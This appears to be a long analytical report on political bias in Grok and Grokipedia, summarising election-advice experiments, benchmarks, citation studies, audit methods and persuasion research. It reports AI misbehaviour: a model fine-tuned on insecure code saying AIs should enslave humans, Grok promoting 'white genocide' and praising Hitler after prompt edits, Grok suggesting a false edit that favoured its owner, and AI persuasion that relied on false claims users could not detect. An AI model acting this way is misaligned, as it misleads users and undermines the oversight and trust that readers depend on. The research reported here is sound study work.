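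An experiment in Japan shows that retrieval can produce a strong political slant that no owner asked for. *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) tested five models during the campaign for the 2026 Lower House election, giving them 36,300 invented voter profiles and asking which party each voter should support. When a profile included left-wing positions, all five models tended to recommend the Japanese Communist Party, even though other parties held the same positions.

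Their explanation is that large Japanese news outlets block AI companies' software from reading their pages, while the Communist Party keeps its website and newspaper open to everyone. The models often mistook the party newspaper for independent journalism. Grok showed some of the largest effects, though Musk is very unlikely to have wanted it to recommend communists. Stating opposition to a constitutional amendment raised the chance of a Communist recommendation by as much as 98 percentage points.

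Miyazaki and Hall also ran Grok 4.1 Fast with and without access to X. This isolates the effect of a source better than Convovo's test, because the model stayed the same. Adding X moved the recommendations slightly to the left. The radical left party Reiwa gained 1.9 points, while the governing Liberal Democrats lost 1.4 and the Communists 1.0. Searching X therefore doesn't make Grok more right-wing everywhere. The researchers suggest that Japanese politicians of all kinds use X, so its effect may differ in the United States.

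Something similar could have happened in the midterm test. OpenAI pays for access to mainstream news, and a model without such deals may rely more on what campaign groups publish for free. This is a guess, but it would explain how a Christian voter guide appeared in 39% of answers without anyone at SpaceXAI choosing it.

Grok has also recommended Democrats. On 4 November 2025, PJ Media's *Grok Recommends Voting Democrat When Given Sample Ballots* described a screenshot in which Grok, shown a sample ballot for Virginia, chose only Democrats. The writer, a conservative, tried part of a California ballot, and Grok recommended supporting Governor Gavin Newsom's redistricting measure. A few screenshots shared by annoyed users are much weaker evidence than 1,437 recorded answers, and they come from a different product and an older model. But they make it unlikely that Grok had always had a fixed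 preference for Republicans.

### Other measurements from 2026

The Washington Post tested six models in June 2026 on political questions that researchers had designed, and sorted the answers by whether they gave left-wing arguments, right-wing arguments or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* stresses that Grok leaned left like the rest. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-wing arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%, Grok 4.3 in 40% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7%. Arya, which the right-wing network Gab advertises as conservative, did so in 50%.

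Grok gave more one-sided right-wing answers than any other model, but it gave even more one-sided left-wing ones. On trans rights it presented only the right-wing position, which is also Musk's. The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone intervened on that topic. A narrow intervention would produce this kind of exception, on one of Musk's favourite subjects in a model that otherwise leans left. But the percentages are consistent with a test of only about 30 questions, so the exception may amount to one or two answers, and many conservatives share Musk's position. The Decoder also objects to how the test scores bias, saying that on some topics the right-wing argument conflicts with scientific consensus and a model should not be marked down for leaving it out.

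A different kind of test put Grok slightly right of centre. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) had eight models act out 20 scenarios, such as a city's decision to install surveillance cameras, under pressure to take a side that increased over four stages. Three language models scored the replies from −100 (fully right-wing) to +100 (fully left-wing). Grok 4.1 averaged −7.8, while the other seven models each averaged between 25 and 39. Grok's scores varied so much between scenarios that its average does not differ reliably from zero.

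However, the judges scored a deliberately balanced reply at 15.5, so the middle of the scale is there rather than at zero. Measured from that point, Grok is about 23 points to the right, as far as Llama, the most left-wing model in the group, is to the left. This comparison rests on a single balanced reply, and one of the judges was Grok 4.1. The paper gives other averages for Grok, including −17.8, so the exact distance is uncertain, but Grok is the rightmost model on every version. Grok opposed a $25 minimum wage and a carbon tax, and it stood out most for moral certainty, scoring 17.9 out of 20 against 10.0 for Claude.

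Search results matter less in role-play than in answering a question about a congressional race, so the result is some evidence that Grok's difference from its rivals isn't due only to its sources. But as Khetan and Khetan acknowledge, a model playing a character may express opinions that it wouldn't give in an ordinary answer.

The best evidence on ordinary writing tasks comes from *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), which asked six models to write essays, posts and memos about 107 policy proposals. The proposals came from questionnaires that help Swedish voters choose a party, and each model received 24,717 requests in Swedish. Grok 4.3 differed most from the others on migration, crime and gender. All six models, including Grok, still came closest to the positions of the Social Democrats, a centre-left party, but the differences in distance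 between the parties were not statistically significant for any model.

Migration and crime are also among the subjects Grok searched for in the American races. Two groups using different languages, tasks and versions of Grok found that it differed from its rivals on the same topics. I count this as modest evidence of a slant in the weights on certain topics, with a general outlook still close to that of the other models.

 

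Such a lean does not necessarily affect every task. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) used Grok 4.1 Fast to label the partisanship of news content to check an OpenAI model's labels. Grok agreed with human coders about as well as the OpenAI model did. A model can evidently recognise partisan language accurately and still favour one side when asked for its opinion.

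Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots given political quizzes, only Grok changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. This is consistent with a company that keeps adjusting its model, but quiz results can't show whether the company changed the prompt or retrained the model.

### Why narrow training can change much else

An owner who moves a slant from the prompt into the weights risks changing how the model behaves on unrelated subjects. Researchers discovered this risk by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't warn the user. The examples contained nothing about politics or ethics, but the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. It wrote that AIs should enslave humans,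 and it proposed leading Nazis as dinner guests. On a set of questions chosen to bring out the effect, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

Betley and colleagues then repeated the training with the same insecure code, but had users say they wanted it for teaching a computer security class. The broad change disappeared, so the code alone had not caused it. In the original training, the model seems to have learned what sort of assistant would secretly give people dangerous code, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere. Training adjusts the weights to make the examples more likely, and either a narrow rule about code or a general shift of character can do that.

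By the same mechanism, a company that rewards Grok for dismissing one newspaper might get a model that also treats doctors and election officials as unreliable. The size of this effect for political opinions is uncertain. It may be smaller than the effect of training a model to hide security holes, because hiding them harms the user and an opinion on immigration doesn't. There is no public evidence that this has happened to Grok. The damage can also be repaired if someone notices it. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that a few hundred good examples largely restored a model that had changed in this way.

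Grok's praise for Hitler in July 2025 looks similar, and people sometimes cite it as an example of emergent misalignment. But if xAI was right to blame old instructions, the mechanism was different, because the weights hadn't changed and deleting the instructions would be enough to stop the behavior. Betley's experiment involved no such instructions. Researchers can tell the two mechanisms apart by running the same model on the same questions without the suspect instructions, as xAI says it did in its unpublished tests.

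### Catching a silent change

Outsiders can't inspect the weights or the hidden text, but they can detect changes with the before-and-after test that Kröger and Barkett tried on Grok 4. They adapted it from a method companies can use to detect whether someone has copied their system prompt. In their experiment with prompts that gave a model a religious outlook, the test missed 4 of 77 altered prompts on each of two OpenAI models and 1 of 77 on Claude. For each model, it also wrongly flagged 1 of the 23 unaltered prompts.

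An audit of Grok would have to run often. The "white genocide" edit lasted about a day and the July instructions 16 hours, so a weekly check could easily have missed both. But frequent checks produce more false alarms. At the usual threshold of 5%, a daily test would produce about 18 false alarms a year if xAI changed nothing. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year near 5%, the auditor would need a threshold of about 1 in 7,300 for each test, and would probably have to collect more answers to detect small changes at that level.

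Changes that don't matter, such as correcting a spelling mistake in a prompt, can also trigger the test. After a positive result, an auditor therefore has to check which way the answers moved, for example by comparing them with the positions of political parties, as Bruinsma and colleagues do. When Grok uses search, its answers will also change with the daily news, so the auditor should keep one series of questions with search off and a second with search on.

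Asking the same questions in several products would help locate the source of a change. If the answers shift in the app but not through the API, the likely cause is the app's prompt or code. If they shift in both, new weights or new hidden text are more likely. Researchers can sometimes hold the model constant by requesting a dated version, as Bruinsma and colleagues did with the Grok 4.3 of 30 April 2026. If the count of extra tokens jumped from 1,240 to 1,500 overnight while the version stayed the same, somebody would almost certainly have edited the hidden text, although an edit of equal length would not change the count.

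Kröger and Barkett could not try their method on the most notorious edit, made in May 2025, because xAI never published the edited prompt. A continuous archive of Grok's answers would have made that prompt less necessary. It would also have recorded, independently of xAI, when the answers shifted, so that anyone could compare those times with the times of Musk's complaints.

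## Grokipedia and its owner's politics

Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Grok writes, is easier to study than Grok's chat answers, which vary from one attempt to the next and may depend on hidden instructions. Every reader sees the same Grokipedia text, and many of its articles have a counterpart on Wikipedia. Musk's part in Grokipedia is also better documented than his part in any prompt edit, because he has described his own instructions. According to EDMO, a European network of disinformation researchers, he said on the All-In podcast on 31 October 2025 that he had asked xAI to have Grok review Wikipedia's top one million articles, add to them or modify them, and delete anything incorrect. He didn't mention a political direction, so only the articles can show whether they follow his politics.

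### How xAI makes the articles

Musk had been attacking Wikipedia for years. He called it woke and an "extension of mainstream media propaganda" (Paoli, 2025, *Elon Musk's 'Grokipedia' cites Wikipedia as a source*). In September 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, suggested that xAI publish the knowledge Grok had gathered and call it Grokipedia. Musk announced the project soon afterwards, then delayed it because he wanted to "purge out the propaganda" from the first version. Grokipedia went online on 27 October with 885,279 articles and had more than six million by mid-January.

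Grok writes Grokipedia's articles, and each carries a note that Grok has fact-checked it. Readers can't edit the text directly, but they can log in, select a passage and suggest a correction, which Grok approves or rejects. Grok also suggests its own changes and decides whether to accept them.

Many of Grokipedia's first articles were adapted from Wikipedia, whose licence allows anyone to copy it with credit. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded 99.8% of Grokipedia in its first days and matched its articles by title with those on English Wikipedia. They cut the articles into passages of a little under 200 words and scored how close in meaning the most similar passages from the two sites were. Identical passages score 1. The 56% of articles that credited Wikipedia averaged 0.90, and the rest averaged 0.77. Passages written separately about the same subject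 would also score well above zero, so 0.77 doesn't mean that Grok copied 77% of the text.

Some Grokipedia articles that don't credit Wikipedia are still copies of its articles. The entry on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in West Bengal, for example, repeats Wikipedia's grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996". Yet Wikipedia and its sister sites account for only about one in 100,000 of Grokipedia's citations. 404 Media noticed that some articles contain the words "Wait, no, can't cite Wiki", which suggests that xAI had instructed Grok not to cite Wikipedia.

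In a random sample of 30,000 articles, Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grok had mostly rewritten Wikipedia's best articles, especially biographies and articles on politics, society and history. Entries on elected officials and controversial topics differed more from Wikipedia than other entries did. An owner who wanted to spread his opinions would begin with these subjects, but so would one who sincerely believed that Wikipedia was biased about politics.

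### Which sources Grok cites

Musk followed up his June 2025 complaint about Grok's sourcing with Grokipedia. On a Lawfare podcast, DiResta said the choice of sources was one of Musk's reasons for building it. Wikipedia's volunteers keep a public list of outlets whose reliability they have debated, with a verdict on each. Triedman and Mantzarlis used that list to grade the citations in Grokipedia and Wikipedia.

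| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to blacklisted sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

The last row is the most striking but also the least fair to Grokipedia, whose articles are much longer and cite about twice as many sources, so each has more chances to include a blacklisted one. Counted by citation rather than by article, blacklisted sources are a little under four times as common as on Wikipedia, not nine times. Grokipedia cites the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cites neither.

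Judging Grokipedia by Wikipedia's own list also favours Wikipedia, because its editors try to follow that list. Triedman is a part-time contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells access to Wikipedia's data, though he did this work independently. However, the researchers found a similar result using reliability scores that other academics had compiled from several expert ratings. On that scale, very low-quality sources made up only 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations, but that was three times their share on Wikipedia.

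Grokipedia's ordinary sources also differ from Wikipedia's. The two encyclopedias share 57 of their 100 most-cited sites. Wikipedia's 100 include 40 mainstream news outlets and two academic sites, while Grokipedia's include 29 news outlets and 19 academic sites. Social networks and other sites with user-written content, including X, supply 2.8% of Grokipedia's citations and 1.5% of Wikipedia's. Grok was therefore relying less on the press, as Musk had wanted, and more on sources ranging from scholarly journals to Reddit.

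PolitiFact found that when a Grokipedia article departed from Wikipedia, the new text often had no reference, cited a source that didn't support it, or added an opinion. In the entry on the Canadian singer Feist, for example, Grok added that her father had died in May 2021 and cited an article from 2017. Errors like this have no political slant, so they are stronger evidence of careless automation than of an owner's agenda.

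### How the two encyclopedias treat politicians

The first studies of political framing were small. *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (2026), by Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues, used a classifier, a program trained to sort text, to place six pairs of Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles on a left-right scale. Both encyclopedias mostly framed their subjects from the left, but Grokipedia was modestly and consistently to the right of Wikipedia, according to the summary in Vlahos, Bied and De Bie's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026). Six pairs are too few to characterise a whole encyclopedia. Hadad and colleagues compared the introductions of 395 pairs on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories and found a systematic difference only on American politics, where Grok's introductions were more admiring and paid less attention to controversy.

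Vlahos and colleagues carried out a much larger comparison, using articles on 1,394 people who served in national governments around the world between 2016 and 2023. Political scientists had scored these people's parties on nine dimensions, including economic policy, immigration, LGBT equality and commitment to democracy. Four language models (Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5) rated each article from −2 (strongly biased against its subject) to +2 (strongly biased in favour).

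On average, the four judges rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased in one direction or the other, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's. All four found more bias in Grokipedia. The gap was widest in Claude's ratings and narrowest in Grok's. Grok gave its own encyclopedia an average bias score of 0.42 and Wikipedia 0.38, a very small difference on this scale.

Grokipedia's articles were generally more favourable to politicians than Wikipedia's, especially to the economic right, but only about as favourable as Wikipedia's to social liberals. For a politician whose party was average on all nine dimensions, the gap was 0.165 points. It grew to about 0.39 if the party was one standard deviation further right on economics, and disappeared if the party was instead one standard deviation more supportive of LGBT equality.

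That pattern matches conservative politics in general more than Musk's in particular, and some results fit his politics poorly. Grokipedia was more favorable to politicians from parties committed to free elections and democratic norms. Vlahos and colleagues do not describe a party's position on immigration, one of Musk's main subjects, as a significant influence on Grokipedia, but Wikipedia was slightly more favorable to politicians from parties that welcome immigration.

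The ratings are fairly rough. All four judges chose the same score for only 24% of the articles, though they were usually within a point of each other. No human raters checked the scores. The prompt's definition of neutrality came from Wikipedia's own policy, which could have biased the comparison. To test this, the researchers removed the definition and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles. About 94% of the ratings kept their direction, so the definition probably made little difference.

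### Koch and Posztos's measure

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, November 2026) is the study that comes closest to testing Musk's influence. It begins with a sentence about Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio. Wikipedia reports that in April 2019 he signed the "Heartbeat Bill", which prohibits abortion once a fetal heartbeat is detectable. Grokipedia reports the same event but opens the sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate".

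Koch and Posztos gave both sentences to a classifier built for political text, which estimates the probability that "the author of this text supports conservatives". The probability was 0.000005 for Wikipedia's sentence and 0.9999996 for Grokipedia's. Both sentences are accurate, but the added phrase is one that DeWine's supporters would use, and it raised the classifier's estimate.

The researchers scored each biography by running every sentence of at least five words through the classifier twice, once for conservatives and once for liberals. They averaged each set of probabilities and subtracted the liberal average from the conservative one to get what they call the lean. DeWine's biography has a lean of 0.056 on Wikipedia and 0.182 on Grokipedia, a shift of 0.126 to the right. Changing one sentence in eight from neutral to plainly conservative would have the same effect.

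DeWine was typical of Republicans. In February 2026, Grokipedia's version was further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of 572 Republicans, and the average shift was also 0.126. Among 590 Democrats, 53% moved right and the average shift was practically zero. Across all 98,013 biographies that the researchers could match, most of them of people outside American politics, the average was 0.002, so Grok doesn't write about everybody in a conservative voice. Much of the site was rewritten in March, but when the researchers collected the articles again on 8 November, five days after the midterm elections, the averages for the same people had hardly changed.

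The Democrats' average conceals movement in both directions, which complicates the apparent favouritism towards Republicans. Koch and Posztos found this by looking at how politicians had voted. For 1,022 current and former members of Congress, they used a standard political science score calculated from recorded votes, which runs from about −1 for the most liberal to +1 for the most conservative. The score is independent of both encyclopedias.

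On Wikipedia, the lean rises by 0.210 for each point on that scale. Some slope is expected, because a fair biography of a conservative describes conservative positions, and the classifier reacts to them. On Grokipedia the slope is 0.437, which is 2.08 times as steep (95% confidence interval 1.99 to 2.17). The ratio is about the same within each party and among current members of Congress. It also holds for the third of article pairs closest in length, so the cause isn't just that Grok writes more about each politician's opinions.

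Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum instead of favouring a party. This is mostly right, but they underplay the general push to the right in their results. The shift is 0.227 for each point of ideology plus a constant 0.067 to the right. On those figures, a Republican at +0.5 moves about 0.18 to the right, while a Democrat at −0.5 moves only about 0.05 to the left. Democrats between −0.3 and zero move right.

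The push and the stretching may have different causes. The push could be a correction of the kind Musk promised, since earlier research cited by Vlahos and colleagues found that Wikipedia associates right-of-centre figures with somewhat more negative sentiment. But correcting that slant would move everybody by a similar amount and would not double the slope. The stretching doesn't look like an owner imposing his opinions either, because the biographies of the most liberal Democrats moved left. A writer who shared Musk's politics would presumably describe those Democrats with hostility, which would move their biographies right.

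Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. Grok's choice of sources could produce this without any instruction. A writer for Prospect counted 98 citations in Grokipedia's entry about him, 23 of them to his own website. Wikipedia's entry about him had 29 citations, three of them to his website. If Grok relies as heavily on politicians' campaign sites, it will pick up conservative language about conservatives and liberal language about liberals. One entry is very weak evidence for this, but anyone could check it by counting the citations to campaign sites in the 1,614 biographies of the November sample.

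This result seems to conflict with that of Vlahos and colleagues, who found social liberals at a disadvantage. The difference may be partly because Koch and Posztos studied only Americans, while Vlahos and colleagues' sample came from many countries. The two studies also measure different things. A liberal politician's biography can use the politician's own vocabulary and still contain less praise than a conservative's biography.

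The classifier's main weakness is that it can't distinguish taking a side from describing one. If Grok reports more of a politician's positions per page, the slope will rise even if every sentence is fair. The DeWine sentence does show framing, but Koch and Posztos chose it as an illustration, and they acknowledge that people would have to label individual sentences to determine how common such cases are. They also can't say whether another company's model would write the biographies the same way. If ChatGPT's biographies showed the same rise in slope, Musk's ownership would have little to do with it.

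### The races where Musk spent money

Musk's political committee, America PAC, reported spending more than $270 million on the 2024 and 2026 elections. If someone at the company were using Grokipedia to help Musk's candidates, the candidates' articles should be further to the right than those of similar Republicans, or at least more sympathetic in a way the classifier would detect. Koch and Posztos compared 27 Republicans in races where the committee had spent at least $100,000 with 31 in races where it had not, but where other outside groups had spent at least $1 million.

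The articles on the first group had shifted right by 0.172 and those on the second by 0.156. The difference is 0.016, with a 95% interval from −0.039 to 0.072, so the true difference could easily be zero. Grok also hadn't edited a larger share of the first group's articles during the campaign (22%, against 26% of the second group's).

This result rules out a large bonus for the politicians Musk's money helped. Other Republicans get a shift of 0.144, and the interval excludes an extra shift of more than half that size, but not a smaller one. If Musk's candidates had received an extra 0.05, making their shift about a third larger than that of other Republicans, a sample of 58 people could well have been too small to detect it.

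The timing also limits what the test could find. Grokipedia made no changes to its articles from about 24 April 2026 until September, so nobody used its normal editing system to help or harm any candidate for most of the midterm campaign.

More importantly, the test compares Musk's Republican allies with other Republicans, so it doesn't measure whether articles follow his opinions. If Grok wrote every article to match Musk's opinions on immigration or gender, both groups would shift equally and the difference would still be close to zero. The null result is therefore compatible with Grokipedia either following Musk's opinions closely or ignoring them.

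Journalists have found some suggestive cases on the subjects that set Musk apart from other conservatives. The Atlantic reported at the launch that Grokipedia presented "white genocide" as actually happening, the same claim that someone had instructed Grok to promote in May. But reporters went looking for entries like this, and nobody has counted how often Grokipedia contradicts Musk on these subjects.

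### Entries on Musk, his companies and his critics

The evidence on how Grokipedia treats Musk himself also comes from journalists who read individual entries. NBC News noticed that his biography, unlike Wikipedia's, left out the gesture he made at Trump's inauguration in January 2025, which many people took for a Nazi salute. Time found that the biography sometimes described him "in rapturous terms" and played down or omitted several controversies. Futurism reported that the entry on Tesla's Cybertruck promoted the vehicle and criticised the media's coverage of it.

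These entries resemble the praise that Grok gave Musk on X a few weeks later, and their cause is just as uncertain. Grok may write about most prominent people as their supporters would, in which case Musk's entry would be admiring even if nobody had set out to favor him. Ruling this out would require comparing his entry with those of other billionaires, and the Cybertruck's with those of rival vehicles.

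Critics of Musk have found false statements about themselves in their Grokipedia entries. DiResta reported that hers repeated a conspiracy theory that her former research team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. But people with no known quarrel with Musk have found false statements too. The historian Richard Evans found several in his entry, and the journalist Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact, found one that confused his career with a baseball coach's. False statements in critics' entries are evidence of hostility only if those entries contain more of them than other people's do.

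A researcher could answer much of this with Koch and Posztos's method. They could list everyone Musk has publicly praised or attacked, match them with people of similar prominence and politics, and compare the two encyclopedias' articles on each. The classifier would need to be asked a different question, such as whether the author admires the subject, because Musk's friends and enemies don't divide neatly by party.

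### Grok as its own editor

The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, studied who suggested changes to Grokipedia during its first months. At first most suggestions came from readers, but Grok's own rose sharply in December 2025 and soon made up more than three-quarters of the total, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions, slightly below the 70% it accepted from people.

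Some of Grok's decisions were sensible. It suggested adding that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had refused an interview with the Fox News host Jesse Watters over his "sexually exploitative rhetoric". It then rejected the suggestion as a "minor interpersonal conflict", and a careful human editor might have decided much the same.

A suggestion for Musk's own entry was much worse. On 30 January 2026 the US government released a batch of files about Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender, which mentioned Musk several times. The next day Grok suggested adding to Musk's biography that the files had never mentioned him. CJR doesn't report whether Grok accepted its own suggestion. Grok's suggestions seem to draw on trending topics and news on X, so it may have picked up the claim from Musk's defenders there. In that case the error would have favoured Musk without his intervening.

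Ryan McGrady, who studies internet platforms at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told CJR that Grokipedia is "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project". Musk does control it, but that does not show he has used that control on particular articles, and CJR found it unclear how much he can affect Grok's decisions.

### The halt and the return

For the first few months, Grok usually approved or rejected a suggestion within about three minutes. On 24 April 2026, the last day before reviews halted, it approved 12 suggestions for the entry on ChatGPT. Every later suggestion was still waiting when DiResta and Robertson checked in the summer, by which time their sample contained 13,002 pending suggestions. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the text.

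Grok's halt in approving suggestions is unlikely to have had a political motive. One test of whether it was avoiding sensitive subjects was a suggestion to add that SpaceX had sold shares to the public, a simple fact that Musk could hardly have wanted to hide. That edit was not made, nor were edits suggested for a second-division football club or for the most-read political entries of either party. Spam wasn't the cause either, since 97% of the suggestions were factual updates, and Grok had been approving about three-quarters of those.

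The shutdown seems to have begun inside the company. Grok's own suggestions, which made up more than half of those in the sample, had tailed off in stages between March and mid-April. The company did not reply when The Verge asked about the halt. The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating* points out that Musk, who used to post about Grokipedia constantly, had not mentioned it since February. He may have lost interest, though his silence is weak evidence of that.

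DiResta and Robertson also found that the record of past edits had changed. On 14 March, xAI appears to have rewritten much of the encyclopedia at once. Each suggested edit was attached to a passage, and when the passage disappeared, the software relabelled many accepted suggestions as "rejected", with the message "Highlighted section not found". The Tow Center's archive shows ten approved edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales. Nine now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include their contents.

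This looks like a technical fault rather than a cover-up, but it damages the record that outsiders rely on. A researcher who calculated acceptance rates from the live site after March would greatly overestimate how strict Grok had been. A public feed of recent changes also disappeared some time between 12 January and 5 March. Without the Tow Center's earlier copy, nobody outside the company could have shown that the labels were wrong.

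Editing resumed in September. By the end of the month Grok had reviewed the entries on Barack Obama and Musk, according to Monakhova (2026), writing for a Russian business site. Version 0.3 followed around 1 October, with a new front page and a redesigned live-edits page that shows more of the recent changes at once, according to *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Koch and Posztos write that Grokipedia has not reviewed readers' edits since about April, but this was out of date by the time they collected their November articles. The redesigned page restores some of what outsiders could see before the halt, but it doesn't show the instructions Grok follows when it makes changes.

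Wikipedia has biases too, and the judges in Vlahos and colleagues' study found many articles there that weren't neutral. But it differs from Grokipedia in how people can respond to bias. Almost a million people edit Wikipedia each year, and anyone can check an article's history to see who reversed whose change and follow the argument on its discussion page. Research that Koch and Posztos cite found less bias in Wikipedia articles that editors had revised more often. In a 2026 study that DiResta and Robertson quote, Mohammadi and Yasseri write that this openness makes bias "visible and contestable", while Grokipedia replaces the openness with "opaque, automated authorship".

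If somebody added "a longstanding pro-life advocate" to DeWine's Wikipedia article, another editor could delete the phrase within minutes, and the two would have to defend their choices in public. A reader who dislikes the phrase on Grokipedia can only send a suggestion to Grok, which wrote it. Thirteen people made more than 40% of the human suggestions in DiResta and Robertson's sample, nearly 40,000 in all. When reviews of suggestions stopped in April, one frequent contributor complained to someone he identified as an xAI employee, who acknowledged the problem but couldn't tell him when it would end.

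## How many people Grok reaches and whether it changes their views

About 117 million people a month were using Grok's AI features at the end of March 2026, up from 89 million three months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026). Social Media Today, citing the same filing, reports that X has about 550 million monthly users, fewer than the 600 million X had claimed for two years. *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026) gives the 550 million figure for SpaceX's whole AI segment, which includes Grok as well as X, so X's own total may be slightly lower. Either way, about one user in five uses Grok in a given month.

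The 117 million probably includes many people who never ask Grok about politics, since someone who only uses it to edit a photo presumably counts too. Grok Bot, the newer app that carries out tasks, is much smaller, with 800,000 paid weekly users by November, according to *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

### Questions asked in public

When someone tags Grok on X, everyone in the thread can read the reply. For *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 1,098,394 posts from 182,707 threads that Grok took part in between March and early October 2025. The most common subjects included Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine, vaccine safety and racial disparities. One user asked Grok to choose between three candidates for president of Nigeria based on competence and credibility, and it picked Peter Obi. The researchers conclude that people mainly use Grok to settle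 heated disputes.

In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) sorted 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025 by what the user wanted. About 37% were requests for information, 18% were requests to check a claim, and only 12.5% were attempts to win or settle a debate. Politics was the most common subject, though, at 38% of the exchanges.

A typical Grok reply also reaches few people besides the user who asked for it, though a small number reach many. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, the median reply had 44 views and no likes. In @GROKSET, Grok's replies averaged 39 likes, compared with 55 for replies by people. These figures are compatible because a few very popular replies can raise an average without affecting the median, and because @GROKSET left out the shortest threads. Most people who saw the "white genocide" and Hitler replies of 2025 probably saw them in screenshots and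 news reports, which presented them as malfunctions.

Bobek and colleagues also found that 77% of users asked Grok only once, and they describe its adoption as shallow. But they used a random sample of Grok's replies, and someone who asked ten questions could easily appear in it only once, so the true share of one-time users must be lower.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand, in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks addressed to Grok or the rival bot Perplexity between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, which implies about 22 million interactions in total. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected a tenth of the replies on X that used one of a few set phrases to ask Grok whether a post was true. They collected 47,899 such replies from January and February 2026, which implies a total of about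 8,000 a day if the sample was representative.

X also has Community Notes, short corrections that volunteers write and rate. Among the posts that Wack and Warren studied, there were about thirty Grok answers for every post that displayed a note. That ratio overstates Grok's share of the audience, because everyone who reads a post can see the note under it. Still, most people who doubted a post got only Grok's verdict. Only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, so readers often had no easy way to check them.

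### Grokipedia's readers, human and machine

DiResta and Robertson report that the web traffic company Similarweb estimated Grokipedia had 6.7 million visits in June 2026, making it the 11,022nd most visited site in the world. Grokipedia's own counters show 83 million views for the entry on Barack Obama since October 2025, and 16 million for Musk's. The Obama figure is very hard to reconcile with Similarweb's estimate. At June's rate, the whole site would have had about 60 million visits in nine months, and most visitors presumably weren't there to read about Obama. Automated programs that download pages could account for much of the difference, though nobody has shown that they do.

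People also come across Grokipedia's text without visiting the site. In an analysis published in March 2026, the marketing software company Ahrefs found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in the answers of AI systems, most often ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, roughly 70 times as many. A citation doesn't show how much of an answer came from the page, but it does mean that Musk's encyclopedia supplies material to products he doesn't control, whose users may never have chosen to use Grok.

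### Government users

The US government is also a customer. In July 2025, less than a week after Grok's posts praising Hitler, the Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. That September the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, arranged for each agency to be able to use Grok for 18 months for 42 cents. In December the Defense Department said it would add Grok to GenAI.mil, an internal platform open to about three million military and civilian staff.

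These announcements show who may use Grok, but not how many officials do or what they ask. A political slant probably makes little difference to most government work. The risk is greater when an official uses Grok to summarise reports on a subject such as immigration, because colleagues may rely on the summary without knowing that Grok wrote it.

### How far a persuasive conversation can move people

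AI models can be very persuasive when someone instructs them to be. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people in Britain discuss a policy question in writing with either a human or an AI, without telling them which. The humans included champion debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters on a 100-point scale of agreement, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

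The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. An owner might therefore be able to mislead people without their noticing, but the effect may not last. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

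Grok 4.20 was one of the six models in that study. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found Grok 4 the least persuasive overall of the models they tested, but more persuasive than an ordinary campaign video. A conversation with Grok 4 raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 18.8 percentage points, compared with 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 13.5 for a video that made the same case. Musk would be unlikely to favour that policy, so the experiment shows that Grok can argue effectively on instruction, but not that it tries to persuade people of its owner's opinions.

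### Eight weeks of quiet argument

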